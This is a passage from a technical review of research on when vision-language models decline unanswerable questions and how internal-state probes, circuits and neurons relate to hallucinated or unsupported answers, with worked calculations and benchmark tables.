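| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 100.0% | 96.7% | 86.0% |
| Average of 8 open models | 11.4% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 96.7% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 100.0% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Average of 3 closed models | 16.3% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 68.4% |

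The open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions, but rejected 78.0% when asked to judge whether they were answerable. For the closed models, the share rose from 16.3% to 94.9%. Both groups also rejected more of the answerable questions when asked to judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 98.7% of the unanswerable questions but also more than 60% of the answerable ones, so its high score partly reflects a general tendency to say "no".

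Direct abstention also varies with the kind of question. Qwen2.5-VL-3B declined none of the 63 unanswerable counting questions but 16 of the 24 about location. The best model on counting declined only 8 of the 63.

A model can also give a wrong reason for a correct judgment. One VAD-R question is about the number on a blue billboard that is too far away and out of focus to read. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a number when it answered directly. When told to judge first and then respond, it called the question unanswerable because, according to its response, the image contained no information about such a billboard. He and Chen count this explanation as wrong because the billboard is in the picture.

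The closed models in this test are their developers' smaller ones, but *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) found a similar pattern in larger models, using a benchmark made partly from altered college-level science questions. When the prompt only allowed abstention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable questions and GPT-5 declined 4.9%. When the prompt stated consequences for wrong answers, the rates rose to 41.7% and 37.2%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 6.5 points for GPT-5.

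Even without the warning, asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 raised abstention to 26.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39.0% for GPT-5. Prompt wording also affects abstention on video. In *VirtueBench* (2026), a test of long-video understanding, Qwen3-VL models refused unanswerable questions less reliably when the instruction to answer honestly was removed.

### Telling questions apart and being willing to decline

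A model that declines more often may have become better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones, or it may only have become more willing to decline. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each question produces an internal score for how strongly evidence seems to be missing, and that the model declines when the score passes a threshold. The scores for answerable and unanswerable questions form two overlapping bell curves.

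Let *H* be the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines and *F* the share of answerable questions that it declines. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ · [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. It is zero if the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart. The threshold, *c*, is positive for a model that is reluctant to decline and negative for one that declines readily.

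He and Chen do not report these quantities, but their averages for the closed models are enough for an example. In direct answering, *H* is 0.163 and *F* is 0.020:

*d*′ = −0.98 + 2.05 ≈ 1.1, and *c* ≈ 1.5

When the models judge answerability, *H* is 0.949 and *F* is 0.316:

*d*′ = 1.64 + 0.48 ≈ 2.1, and *c* ≈ −0.6

Both the threshold and *d*′ changed. If the explicit question had moved only the threshold and left *d*′ at 1.1, a model that declined 31.6% of answerable questions would have declined about 72% of unanswerable ones. A greater willingness to decline could therefore account for most of the rise from 16.3% to 94.9%, but the rest requires better discrimination.

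This calculation is illustrative, because it treats the average of three different models as one model. GPT-5.4 mini never declined an answerable question in direct answering, so its *d*′ has no finite value there. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, *d*′ rises from about 1.2 to 2.6, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 0.8 to 1.9. The direct-answering value also depends on only about nine cases in which a model declined an answerable question. The two tasks differ in more than the threshold, because one prompt produces free text that another model sorts and the other produces a yes or no.

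The same signal can give very different results depending on the threshold. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, added an abstention probe to a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained for question answering. At the probe's default threshold, the model withheld 298 answers that it had previously got right. With a threshold chosen on separate calibration data, the model withheld only 8 correct answers and still declined 74% of the unanswerable questions.

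Prompts can make a model abstain too often. When Hasanov and colleagues told LLaVA-1.6 to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it declined 93.8% of the unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 6.1%.

### The answerability direction

To find out whether the models register missing evidence when they answer directly, He and Chen looked for a sign of it in the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the answerable training questions and subtracted the average over the unanswerable ones:

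*d* = *μ*(answerable) − *μ*(unanswerable)

This difference of class means is the answerability direction. A new question's score is its position along that direction,

score = (*h* − *m*) · *d* / (‖*d*‖ · *σ*)

where *h* is the question's hidden state, *m* is the midpoint between the two averages, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the training questions' positions. A positive score puts the question on the answerable side.

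They calculated one direction for direct answering and another for explicit judgment, then tested whether the judgment direction also works on hidden states from direct answering. At layer 31 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, scoring along the judgment direction gave an AUROC of 0.900 for hidden states from direct answering and 0.9195 for those from explicit judgment. At layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUROCs were 0.940 and 0.945.

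When Qwen2.5-VL-3B is about to answer directly, its hidden state already contains enough information to rank an answerable question above an unanswerable one about nine times in ten, yet the model declines only 13.3% of the unanswerable questions. This ranking is much stronger evidence than a probe that detects a black image, because brightness can't explain it. In He and Chen's checks, neither the question nor the image alone predicted whether a question was answerable, so the score probably depends on how the two fit together. They did not confirm this by keeping a question fixed and replacing its photograph with one that contains the answer.

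These results also do not establish what the score represents. More than half of the unanswerable questions are about something too small or indistinct to make out, so the direction could partly track how visible the target is. He and Chen do not report whether the direction separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones about hard-to-see targets. They also measured these AUROC values on the same 326 development questions they used to compare layers, so the values may be slightly too high.

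The model's hidden state differs between the two prompts even though the AUROC values are similar. AUROC does not change when a new prompt shifts every question's score by the same amount. In the final layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, changing the prompt moved the average hidden state by 10.3 units along the judgment direction and by 91.1 units at right angles to it. The information about answerability lies along a similar direction under both prompts, but much of the rest of the hidden state changes, including whatever prepares the model to output "yes" or "no" instead of an answer.

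Most importantly, He and Chen did not test whether pushing the hidden states along this direction would make the model start to decline. In their closest experiment, they took a model they had already trained to output a decision to answer or abstain, and added a training penalty that drew its direct-answering scores towards the original model's judgment scores. The accuracy of its decisions rose only from 76.67% to 77.33%. This suggests that the score has little influence on the decision, but the evidence is weak because the penalty had a small weight and the two sets of scores already separated the questions about equally well. Their full training method, Rep2Act, which a later section covers, trains the decision itself.

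### Signals that do not carry over to other tests

He and Chen tested a classifier, trained on VAD-R, that predicts answerability from the scores Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives to every possible first word of its reply. Its AUROC was 0.907 on the VAD-R test set, so the scores contain information about answerability even when the most probable word begins an ordinary answer. On two other benchmarks, TUBench (0.571) and UNK-VQA (0.556), its AUROC was close to chance. If the models had a general signal of missing evidence, the classifier should have worked on those benchmarks too.

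Kim, Song and Lim (2026), in *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability*, also got results near chance, even though they trained their probes on UNK-VQA itself. They used InstructBLIP, an older model, and a balanced set of 10,000 questions. They tried the model's confidence, its internal representations, the match between image and question, and combinations of these, with test AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.54. A more flexible classifier reached 0.77 on its training data but only 0.51 on the test data.

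They also removed the part of the image that each question was about. The model's confidence in its original answer fell by 0.143 on average, compared with 0.026 when they removed a random area of the same size. The answer therefore depended on the relevant part of the picture, but the size of the drop predicted whether the question was answerable no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). A model can rely heavily on the woman's visible buttons to produce a count even though her arm hides the others.

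This result does not directly contradict He and Chen's. The InstructBLIP probes used representations of the question and a module that compresses the image before it reaches the language model, not the decoder's hidden state at the end of the prompt. UNK-VQA also defines unanswerable questions more broadly. Only 22.6% of the unanswerable questions in this sample were unanswerable because the image lacked information. Others were hard to understand, had several plausible answers, or needed specialist knowledge, so a signal for hidden or tiny objects would not help much with them.

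Hasanov and colleagues found that the type of problem also mattered within one model. They selected sparse-autoencoder features in LLaVA-1.6 that distinguished questions it correctly declined from questions it correctly answered. As a detector on new benchmarks, these features worked best when the question did not fit the image or the options did not fit the question, and worst when only the correct option was missing. The researchers conclude that abstention does not depend on a single signal. So far, models appear to register some kinds of missing evidence in real photographs, but a probe that works for one kind may fail on another.

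### Why a model might answer anyway

He and Chen suggest that training is responsible. Developers reward models for helpful, substantive replies, which could make an answer more probable whatever the hidden states contain. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing the same model before and after that training.

In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared two rewards for training a small Qwen model on images whose ambiguity mattered for safety, such as unlabelled capsules that might or might not be vitamins. One reward scored only the outcome, while the other separately scored whether the model described the image correctly and whether its confidence suited that description. They report that the second reward considerably increased abstention on ambiguous images, while accuracy on clear images stayed close to that of the outcome-trained model. In *Abstain-R1*,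 Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) similarly improved abstention in a text-only model by rewarding it for declining unanswerable questions and identifying what was missing.

These experiments show that rewards can change how often a model declines, but not that rewards for answering caused the original problem. *VirtueBench* complicates that explanation. It found that versions of models trained to reason at length refused unanswerable questions more accurately than the ordinary versions, and it attributes this to reinforcement learning. If so, reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more inclined to answer, and its effect depends on what the rewards favour.

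Training could explain where the tendency to answer comes from, but not how it prevails inside the network over a signal that evidence is missing. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions without images. The unanswerable ones had no definitive answer, came with a passage that lacked the answer, or needed a document that was missing. For each question, they compared the scores (logits) of possible first words:

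margin = highest score of a word that begins an answer − highest score of a word that begins a deferral

Deferrals include phrases such as "Don't know" and "Insufficient evidence". The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or deferred in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions (average AUROC 0.811), but its sign still indicated answering for 27% of them.

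Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, the margin is approximately the sum of contributions from individual attention heads and feed-forward parts. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to close every gate, and counted components whose gates stayed open as promoting commitment, meaning an answer. Separately, they applied pressure to open every gate, and counted those whose gates stayed closed as promoting abstention. The researchers call these two groups together the commit-abstain circuit, which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

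The components that promote committing to an answer tended to be in earlier layers. The margin rose towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model declined. When the model correctly declined, the later layers then lowered the margin sharply. When it wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the drop after that was too small to reverse the rise.

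Nguyen and colleagues amplified the outputs of these components by up to three times to test whether they affect the decision. When the abstention components were amplified, the model wrongly answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but wrongly declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Amplifying the commitment components had the opposite effect. Under the assumptions of the earlier signal-detection example, *d*′ stays at about 1.0 or 1.1 throughout. The components therefore influence whether the model declines, but amplifying them mostly moves the threshold for declining and does little to help the model tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

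In the ablation tests, removing the abstention components made models answer more often, as expected, but so did removing the commitment components. The second ablation changed 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. It also lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for removing random components. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the commitment components help to maintain the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. They don't simply push a model to answer, so a developer couldn't make it decline more often just by removing them.

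A late correction that is too weak would explain why Qwen2.5-VL-3B gives a number for the billboard even though it has a detectable internal signal of missing evidence. He and Chen's probes also worked best in the later layers, though the information may take effect in a different layer from the one where a probe works best. Nguyen and colleagues did not test questions about images, where the signal of missing evidence has to come from the image tokens. To test the explanation on such questions, researchers could track the same margin in a vision-language model as it answers VAD-R questions, with and without an instruction to decline when the picture shows too little, and then remove the components whose contributions change.

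## Can unsupported content be detected from a model's internal states?

He and Chen used probes to look for a sign that a question has no answer in the picture. Other researchers have tried to predict directly whether a model's answer, or one object in its caption, will be wrong. The usefulness of such a detector depends partly on when its score is available. A system can decline without generating anything if it has the score before the first word, but if the score is computed from the finished answer, the system can only withhold or correct that answer.

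### Before the first word

Kogilathota and colleagues gave eight open models, with 2.2 to 12 billion parameters, 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Before each model began its answer, they recorded the average output of its vision encoder and, at five depths in the decoder, the hidden states at the last image token and the last question token. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it as hallucinated if it invented something or was plainly wrong. For each reading, the researchers trained a small three-layer network to predict that label.

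The table gives the AUROC of these predictions.

| Model | Vision encoder | Last image token, final layer | End of question, first layer | End of question, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 (final) |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 (halfway) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.91 (three-quarters) |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.94 (halfway) |
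| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.92 (three-quarters) |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 (first) |
| Phi-4 (5.6B) | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.93 (three-quarters) |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.93 (three-quarters) |

In seven of the eight models, detection worked best at the end of the question, usually in the second half of the network. The exception was FastVLM, where the highest value (0.71) was at the last image token, halfway through the decoder.

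Some of this performance probably comes from recognising the kind of question. In Qwen2.5-VL, Llama and Phi-4, the probe reached 0.86 at the first layer, where the model has had little chance to compare the question with the image. Kogilathota and colleagues pooled the six benchmarks and split them at random, so the same kinds of question appeared in training and testing. Models hallucinate much more on some kinds than on others, so a probe could rank answers fairly well without information about whether a claim fits its image. When the researchers looked at four types of error separately, the average AUROC at the end of the question ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. On questions about video and the order of events, where the models hallucinated 47% of the time, the average was 0.46, slightly worse than chance, though there were only 170 such questions.

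The results for LLaVA-NeXT and SmolVLM2 are better evidence that the decoder computes a signal, since their AUROC starts at 0.50 and rises above 0.90 in later layers. The main experiments include an image-only probe (the vision-encoder column) but no probe trained on the question text alone, which would help show how much of that rise depends on the image.

The labels also include mistakes in mathematics and in recognising famous people, so the probe predicts wrong answers in general, not just those that lack visual evidence. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a 200-answer sample. But only about 11% of all answers were labelled as hallucinated, so even a few percent of wrong labels could make up a large share of the positive cases.

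The low rate of hallucination also affects practical use. Suppose that 110 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and that a detector has an AUROC of 0.90, with scores that follow the two bell curves of the earlier signal-detection example. At a threshold that catches 88 of the 110, the detector would also flag about 148 correct answers. A system that declined every flagged question would withhold more correct answers than hallucinated ones.

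Performance can also fall sharply on a new dataset. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary hidden-state probe on LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to one part of POPE, the object-presence test. The probe's performance fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect, a set of detailed image descriptions in which experts had marked the errors. Rotating, blurring or brightening the POPE images without changing the correct answers cut this type of probe's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.77. The paper's own detector compresses the outputs of all the attention heads, keeping as little information as it can while still predicting the label. Its AUROC fell less on the altered images, from 0.97 to 0.89. Both detectors read the end of the answer, so these results don't measure how well HALP transfers, but they show that a high score on one benchmark can overstate what a probe has learned.

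### At the mention of an object

A long caption may be mostly right but name one wrong object, so a single score before the first word is of limited use. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) checks each object as the model names it. The system pauses the caption and asks the same model, with the image but without the caption so far, "Is there a *X* in this image?" If the system judges the object too risky, it returns to the point before the object's name, bans the word and lets the model continue.

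This self-check is already a strong detector. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" for 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented, and their probability of answering "yes" separated real from invented objects with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95. He and Chen found a similar gap between judging and answering.

The self-check fails on the other 38% to 56% of invented objects, for which the model again answers "yes", with probabilities that overlap those for real objects. Wang and Lai therefore added a linear classifier that reads the hidden state at the first token of the object's name. They trained it without human labels, using four signs that a mention may be unsupported:

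- The hidden state changes little when a plain grey image replaces the photograph.
- It is unlike the hidden states at other object mentions.
- The text has drifted away from the content of the image tokens.
- The model is undecided about the next word in a late layer.

The system ranked mentions by the four signs together, treated the most suspicious 12.5% as invented and the least suspicious half as real, and trained the classifier on those provisional labels.

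The classifier worked best 40% to 60% of the way through the network in all four models tested, as did a comparison probe trained on the benchmarks' official labels. To test whether the classifier improved on the self-check, Wang and Lai grouped mentions that had received similar "yes" probabilities. Within these groups, the self-check alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77, and adding the hidden states raised this to between 0.65 and 0.86. The hidden states therefore contain information about unsupported objects that the model's yes-or-no answer does not reflect.

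Adding the hidden states to the self-check brings only a small practical gain, because the self-check already catches most of the invented objects that can be caught. With the same number of refusals, the combination let through 22 fewer invented objects than the self-check alone across four models on COCO, a standard set of photographs (95% confidence interval 6 to 39). On AMBER, a second test, the difference was 8 and not statistically significant. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 COCO images, with the system set to refuse a fifth of all mentions, the self-check alone cut invented objects from 431 to 210 and removed 76 real objects. The combination cut invented objects to 183 and removed 50 real ones.

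CLOSE largely avoids the problem of transfer, because it keeps retraining on the unlabelled images it processes and needs only 100 to 200 of them to start. The individual signs do not transfer well between models. Drift away from the image had an AUROC of 0.72 in LLaVA-1.5 but 0.51 in Qwen3-VL, while unusual hidden states had 0.53 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 in Qwen3-VL. The hidden state at an object's name also encodes the name, so some of the classifier's accuracy may come from learning that models invent some objects more often than others. Comparing it with a classifier given only the name and the preceding caption would measure this.

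Errors in the official labels are common enough to distort such evaluations. CHAIR's script counted 440 invented objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, but Wang and Lai found that 127 of these were miscounts. For example, the script counted the colour orange as the fruit and "no dog" as a claim that a dog was present.

Signs of an invented object can appear shortly before the model names it. In *HALMES* (2026), a study of attention patterns in captions, models about to name an absent object gave less weight to the prompt and to their own earlier text as they approached the noun. They attended less to the image in the early layers than when they named real objects, but more in the middle and deep layers. High attention to the image in later layers therefore does not guarantee that the image supports the next word.

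### Comparing a claim with and without the image

Once a model has produced a claim, another test is to measure how much the image contributed to its probability. This uses the model's outputs and needs no access to its hidden states. Han, Cho and Hong (2026), in *From Token Correction to Claim Admission*, treat each sentence of a caption as a claim *c* and calculate

*E*(*c*) = *ℓ*(*c* | image) − *ℓ*(*c* | null input)

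where *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token of the sentence, given the prompt and the caption so far. The null input is an array of zeros in place of the processed image. Hong and Quan's anomaly score has the same form, but it compares statements about the picture being black, whereas this score applies to the model's own claims.

For an example with invented numbers, take the photograph of the woman in overalls and the sentence "She wears denim overalls", counted as four tokens. With the photograph, their log-probabilities are −0.3, −0.6, −0.7 and −0.4, an average of −0.5. With the null input they are −0.4, −1.0, −2.9 and −1.7, an average of −1.5. The score is

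*E* = −0.5 − (−1.5) = 1.0

Suppose the caption continues with "She carries a handbag", though there is no handbag. This sentence's average is −0.60 with the photograph and −0.65 with the null input, so *E* is 0.05. The two sentences are about equally probable given the photograph, but the image contributed almost nothing to the second. Han and colleagues set the threshold for LLaVA-1.5 at 0.25, so their method would delete the second sentence and everything after it. The method always keeps the first sentence.

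On 500-image samples from COCO, this reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 21.9% to 10.9%. Shortening the captions would have achieved some of that reduction by itself, because in the unedited captions 4.1% of the objects in the first sentence were invented, compared with 17.9% in the fourth sentence and later.

The comparison includes a text-only baseline, since the null run measures how plausible the sentence is without the image. However, a high score shows only that the image made the claim more probable. A suggestive scene can do that even when the object is missing, as in Lan and colleagues' tests with edited photographs. Han and colleagues therefore describe the score as evidence relative to the null input, not as a measure of correctness.

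The researchers also tried using the score in place of the model's own yes-or-no decision. On POPE, it did about as well as the model, with an F1 (a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms) of 85.0 against 84.1. On MME, a broader test of perception and reasoning, the total fell from 1,682 points to 703. Using the score to adjust the model's decision worked better on both, but they had to choose the settings separately for each model and benchmark.

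The choice of null input also matters. A black image gave similar results to the zero array, but using an unrelated photograph as the reference left more invented objects in the captions. The unrelated photograph supplies its own evidence, so comparing against it no longer isolates what the original image contributed.

### After the answer

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for a sign that a model had ignored an image it was given. They also call such a response a mirage, even though the model did receive an image. A correct answer alone doesn't show whether the model used the image, so they ran each question with and without it and compared the two responses. They labelled the response with the image as mirage-like if both responses gave the same answer and their word counts had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions.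 They labelled it as non-mirage if the response without the image expressed uncertainty or stated that the question needed an image. They excluded cases where the model confidently gave two different answers.

GPT-4o mini rephrased each question four times without changing its meaning. When one wording led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage response, one example of each formed a pair with the same image and nearly the same question but opposite labels. This pairing was meant to keep a probe from learning the topic of the question.

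An ordinary probe used the hidden states for the response from the run with the image, usually averaged over the response's words. A difference probe used those hidden states minus the corresponding ones from the run without the image. The researchers trained both probes on the pairs, then tested them on separate responses from the wider set of labelled examples, with equal numbers of each label, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares their accuracy on that test with that of a text baseline that used only the words and word pairs in the response.

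| Model and benchmark | Paired examples for training | Text baseline | Ordinary probe | Difference probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 98 | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 48 | 57.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 18 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 222 | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, MMMU-Pro | 314 | 54.8% | 57.8% | 79.4% |
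| Qwen3-VL-32B, MedXpertQA | 202 | 45.5% | 57.2% | 76.2% |

The difference probes' results look much stronger, but these probes have access to both responses, and the label comes from comparing those responses. If the run without the image ended in "I cannot tell without the scan", the averaged hidden states will reflect that sentence. The probe could then recover the label by detecting the refusal, without any separate sign that the model had ignored its image. Both kinds of probe need the finished text, so neither could warn a user before the model answers, and the difference probe also needs a second run.

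The ordinary probes provide a fairer test. When trained on paired data, they beat the text baseline by 1 to 13 percentage points. Some of these margins are too small to mean much, especially for Ovis on MedXpertQA, where there were only 18 paired examples to learn from. A probe on the feed-forward outputs of Ovis scored 63.3% on MedXpertQA, below the baseline's 66.7%, although Ben-Levi and colleagues state that their linear probes trained on paired data beat the baseline everywhere. Without the pairing, the baseline beat the ordinary hidden-state probe in all six combinations of model and benchmark, so most of what such a probe learns from unpaired data could come from the wording of the response.

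The labels may be wrong in both directions. A model that answers "pneumonia" both with and without an X-ray may have used the image when it had one and guessed when it didn't. A model that admits it can't answer without the image may still ignore the image when it has one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which compares its own method with these probes, notes that the probes had no wrong-image condition. Supplying a different X-ray would help, since a model that uses the image should change its answer when the correct answer changes.

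Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two kinds. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it constructs a false picture internally and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions give few clues. When GPT-5 mini judged whether a person would need the image, it answered yes for 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirage-like responses, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They also measured how much the question's wording raised the probability that Ovis gave the correct answer:

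PHI = log *p*(correct answer | question) − log *p*(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

The average was −0.41 on VQA-RAD, 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the wording helped on the two benchmarks where the probes did worse.

These results fit the proposal, but they do not show that a false picture exists inside the model. VQA-RAD differs from the other two benchmarks in many ways, including the format of its questions, and any of these differences could make its responses easier to separate. If mixing the two kinds had confused the probes, training only on questions that need the image should have helped, but accuracy on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA stayed near 60%. The researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis and suggest testing it with steering, ablation or activation patching.

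### Readable signals that may not affect the answer

A detector can be useful even if it reads a signal the model never uses, but such a signal can't explain why the model fabricates or declines. Hong and Quan cite patching results by Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, as a sign that a readable signal may have no causal effect on the model's output.

Zhang studied errors by LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on POPE. Zhang used the logit lens, which applied each model's final output step to the hidden states of its middle layers, to see which answer was most probable at that stage. In 74.5%, 91.0% and 68.5% of the models' errors, respectively, the correct answer was the most probable word in at least one middle layer.

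Zhang then replaced hidden states in these runs with states from questions the model had answered correctly, one layer and position at a time. No setting corrected any of 50 LLaVA errors or 44 Qwen errors, and the best setting for InternVL3 corrected 1 of 50. Replacing the outputs of single attention heads had no effect in 12,600 runs of Qwen. The only head that changed any answers was in layer 20 of InternVL3, although its output did not directly favour "yes" or "no". Zhang concludes that the models encode the correct answer but do not use it.

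The encoded answer may be less informative than it seems. When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers favoured "yes" 95% to 100% of the time. When it wrongly answered "yes", they favoured the correct "no" less than 5% of the time. Middle layers that favour "yes" regardless of the image would produce this pattern, and would appear to encode the right answer whenever the model wrongly answered "no".

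The patching test also has a design problem. Zhang paired each error only with a question whose correct answer was the opposite, so that the replacement state could not simply supply the right answer. But POPE has only two answers, so if the model wrongly answered "no" about the overalls, the replacement state came from a question to which it had correctly answered "no". Such a state is unlikely to change the answer to "yes", even if states at that layer strongly control the output. The absence of flips is therefore weak evidence that the signal does not affect the answer. A more informative test would patch in a state from a matched picture for which the model correctly answered "yes" and check whether the answer changes to "yes".

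Broader replacements do have large effects. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on images that conflict with what the models have learned to expect. Replacing the hidden states at every token position in one layer with those from a standard run changed 60% to 84% of outputs from the answer the image supported to the expected one. Replacing the states at the image tokens alone produced most of the effect. Because this replaces nearly everything the model has extracted from the image, it shows that the answer depends on information passing through that layer, but not which information matters. The intervention never moved an answer towards the one the image supported.

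Probe results and the model's answers may differ partly because the image's influence on the output rises late in the model. According to *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the correct answer can be readable in intermediate layers while changes to the image still have little influence on the output. That influence then rises sharply in a late layer. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, interventions traced the sharpest rise to attention in layer 27. Patching a single position in a middle layer may also have little effect, even when the information there matters, because later attention can still draw on the unpatched image tokens.

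Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that a detector can help find the parts of a model that affect fabrication. When their detector gave a high risk score, they calculated which attention heads contributed most to it, weakened those heads and generated the word again. The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell from 59.3% to 44.9%, and accuracy on POPE rose from 82.6% to 83.7%. An existing method that strengthens attention to the image without using a detector reduced the share to 46.7%. The main results don't compare weakening the selected heads with weakening the same number of randomly chosen ones, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the selection.

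## Are there neurons that check words against the image?

Kim and colleagues report that individual neurons in the feed-forward parts of vision-language models respond when a word in the question has no counterpart in the image. They call these visual absence-aware neurons. A model that relied on them could use them to check the word "dress" against a photograph of overalls.

### Finding the neurons

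The test used 600 pairs of images, and the two images in each pair differ in one subject, verb or object. Each image has two yes-or-no questions, one with the word that fits it and one with the word that fits the other image. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 88.6% on neutral questions, such as "What is the dog lying on?", but 71.5% on the yes-or-no questions, even though those are much easier to guess correctly.

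For a neuron to check the word "dress" against the image, attention would first have to bring visual information to that word. The feed-forward part could then compare the two. This fits *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), which compared 15 model variants and found that attention mostly rearranges existing information while feed-forward parts compute new features. Li (2026) also found that attention in the middle layers is critical to combining image and text information.

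A feed-forward neuron's activation is a single number at each token. The layer multiplies a fixed vector by this number and adds the result to the hidden state. Kim and colleagues recorded the activations of all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA-1.5 at the word that differed between the two questions, using only questions the model had answered correctly.

For each neuron, they sorted the activations into bins and compared the distribution for words that fit the image with the distribution for words that did not:

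sensitivity score = 1 − Σ √(*p*ₖ · *q*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of fitting words whose activation falls in bin *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share of absent words in the same bin. The sum is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no bin in common.

Suppose that a neuron has three bins, for low, medium and high activation. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for fitting words, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for absent words. The score is then

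1 − (√0.07 + √0.06 + √0.06) ≈ 1 − (0.265 + 0.245 + 0.245) ≈ 0.25

This invented neuron is usually less active when the word matches the image and more active when it doesn't, but the two distributions overlap a lot. The score ignores the direction of the difference, so a neuron that was less active for words that don't match could score just as high.

The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in the middle layers, both in LLaVA-1.5 and in the other models that Kim and colleagues examined. To rule out that these neurons simply respond to particular words, the researchers compared activations for the same word with an image that showed the thing and an image that did not. These activations were less alike than those for two different words for things not shown. The neurons therefore respond to how the word relates to the image, as a check on visual evidence would have to. These visual-absence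 neurons respond across many concepts, whereas some neurons in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) represent only one, such as those active both for image patches showing doughnuts and for words about doughnuts.

### Switching the neurons off

Kim and colleagues then zeroed or doubled the activations of the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 8 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5 at the meaningful words of the question. These 900 neurons make up about 0.26% of the total. The researchers did the same to 900 randomly chosen neurons.

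| Change to LLaVA-1.5 | Correct when the answer is "Yes" | Correct when the answer is "No" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 48.0% |
| Zero the high-scoring neurons | 96.0% | 41.5% |
| Zero random neurons | 95.2% | 48.5% |
| Double the high-scoring neurons | 95.2% | 50.5% |
| Double random neurons | 95.2% | 47.7% |

Zeroing the high-scoring neurons made the model accept more words for things the image did not show. Doubling them made it accept fewer, without making it reject more words that fit the image. These effects are expected if the neurons check words against the image, and they are better causal evidence than a probe can provide.

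But the effects are small. With the neurons set to zero, the model still gave 86% as many correct "No" answers as before, so most of its correct denials don't depend on these 900 neurons. Other neurons may carry the same information. The gain from doubling amounts to 15 questions in every 600, and Kim and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With the neurons zeroed, the model also answered "Yes" slightly more often when that was correct. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for abstention, *d*′ falls only from about 1.61 to 1.54, so much of the effect could be a general shift towards "Yes".

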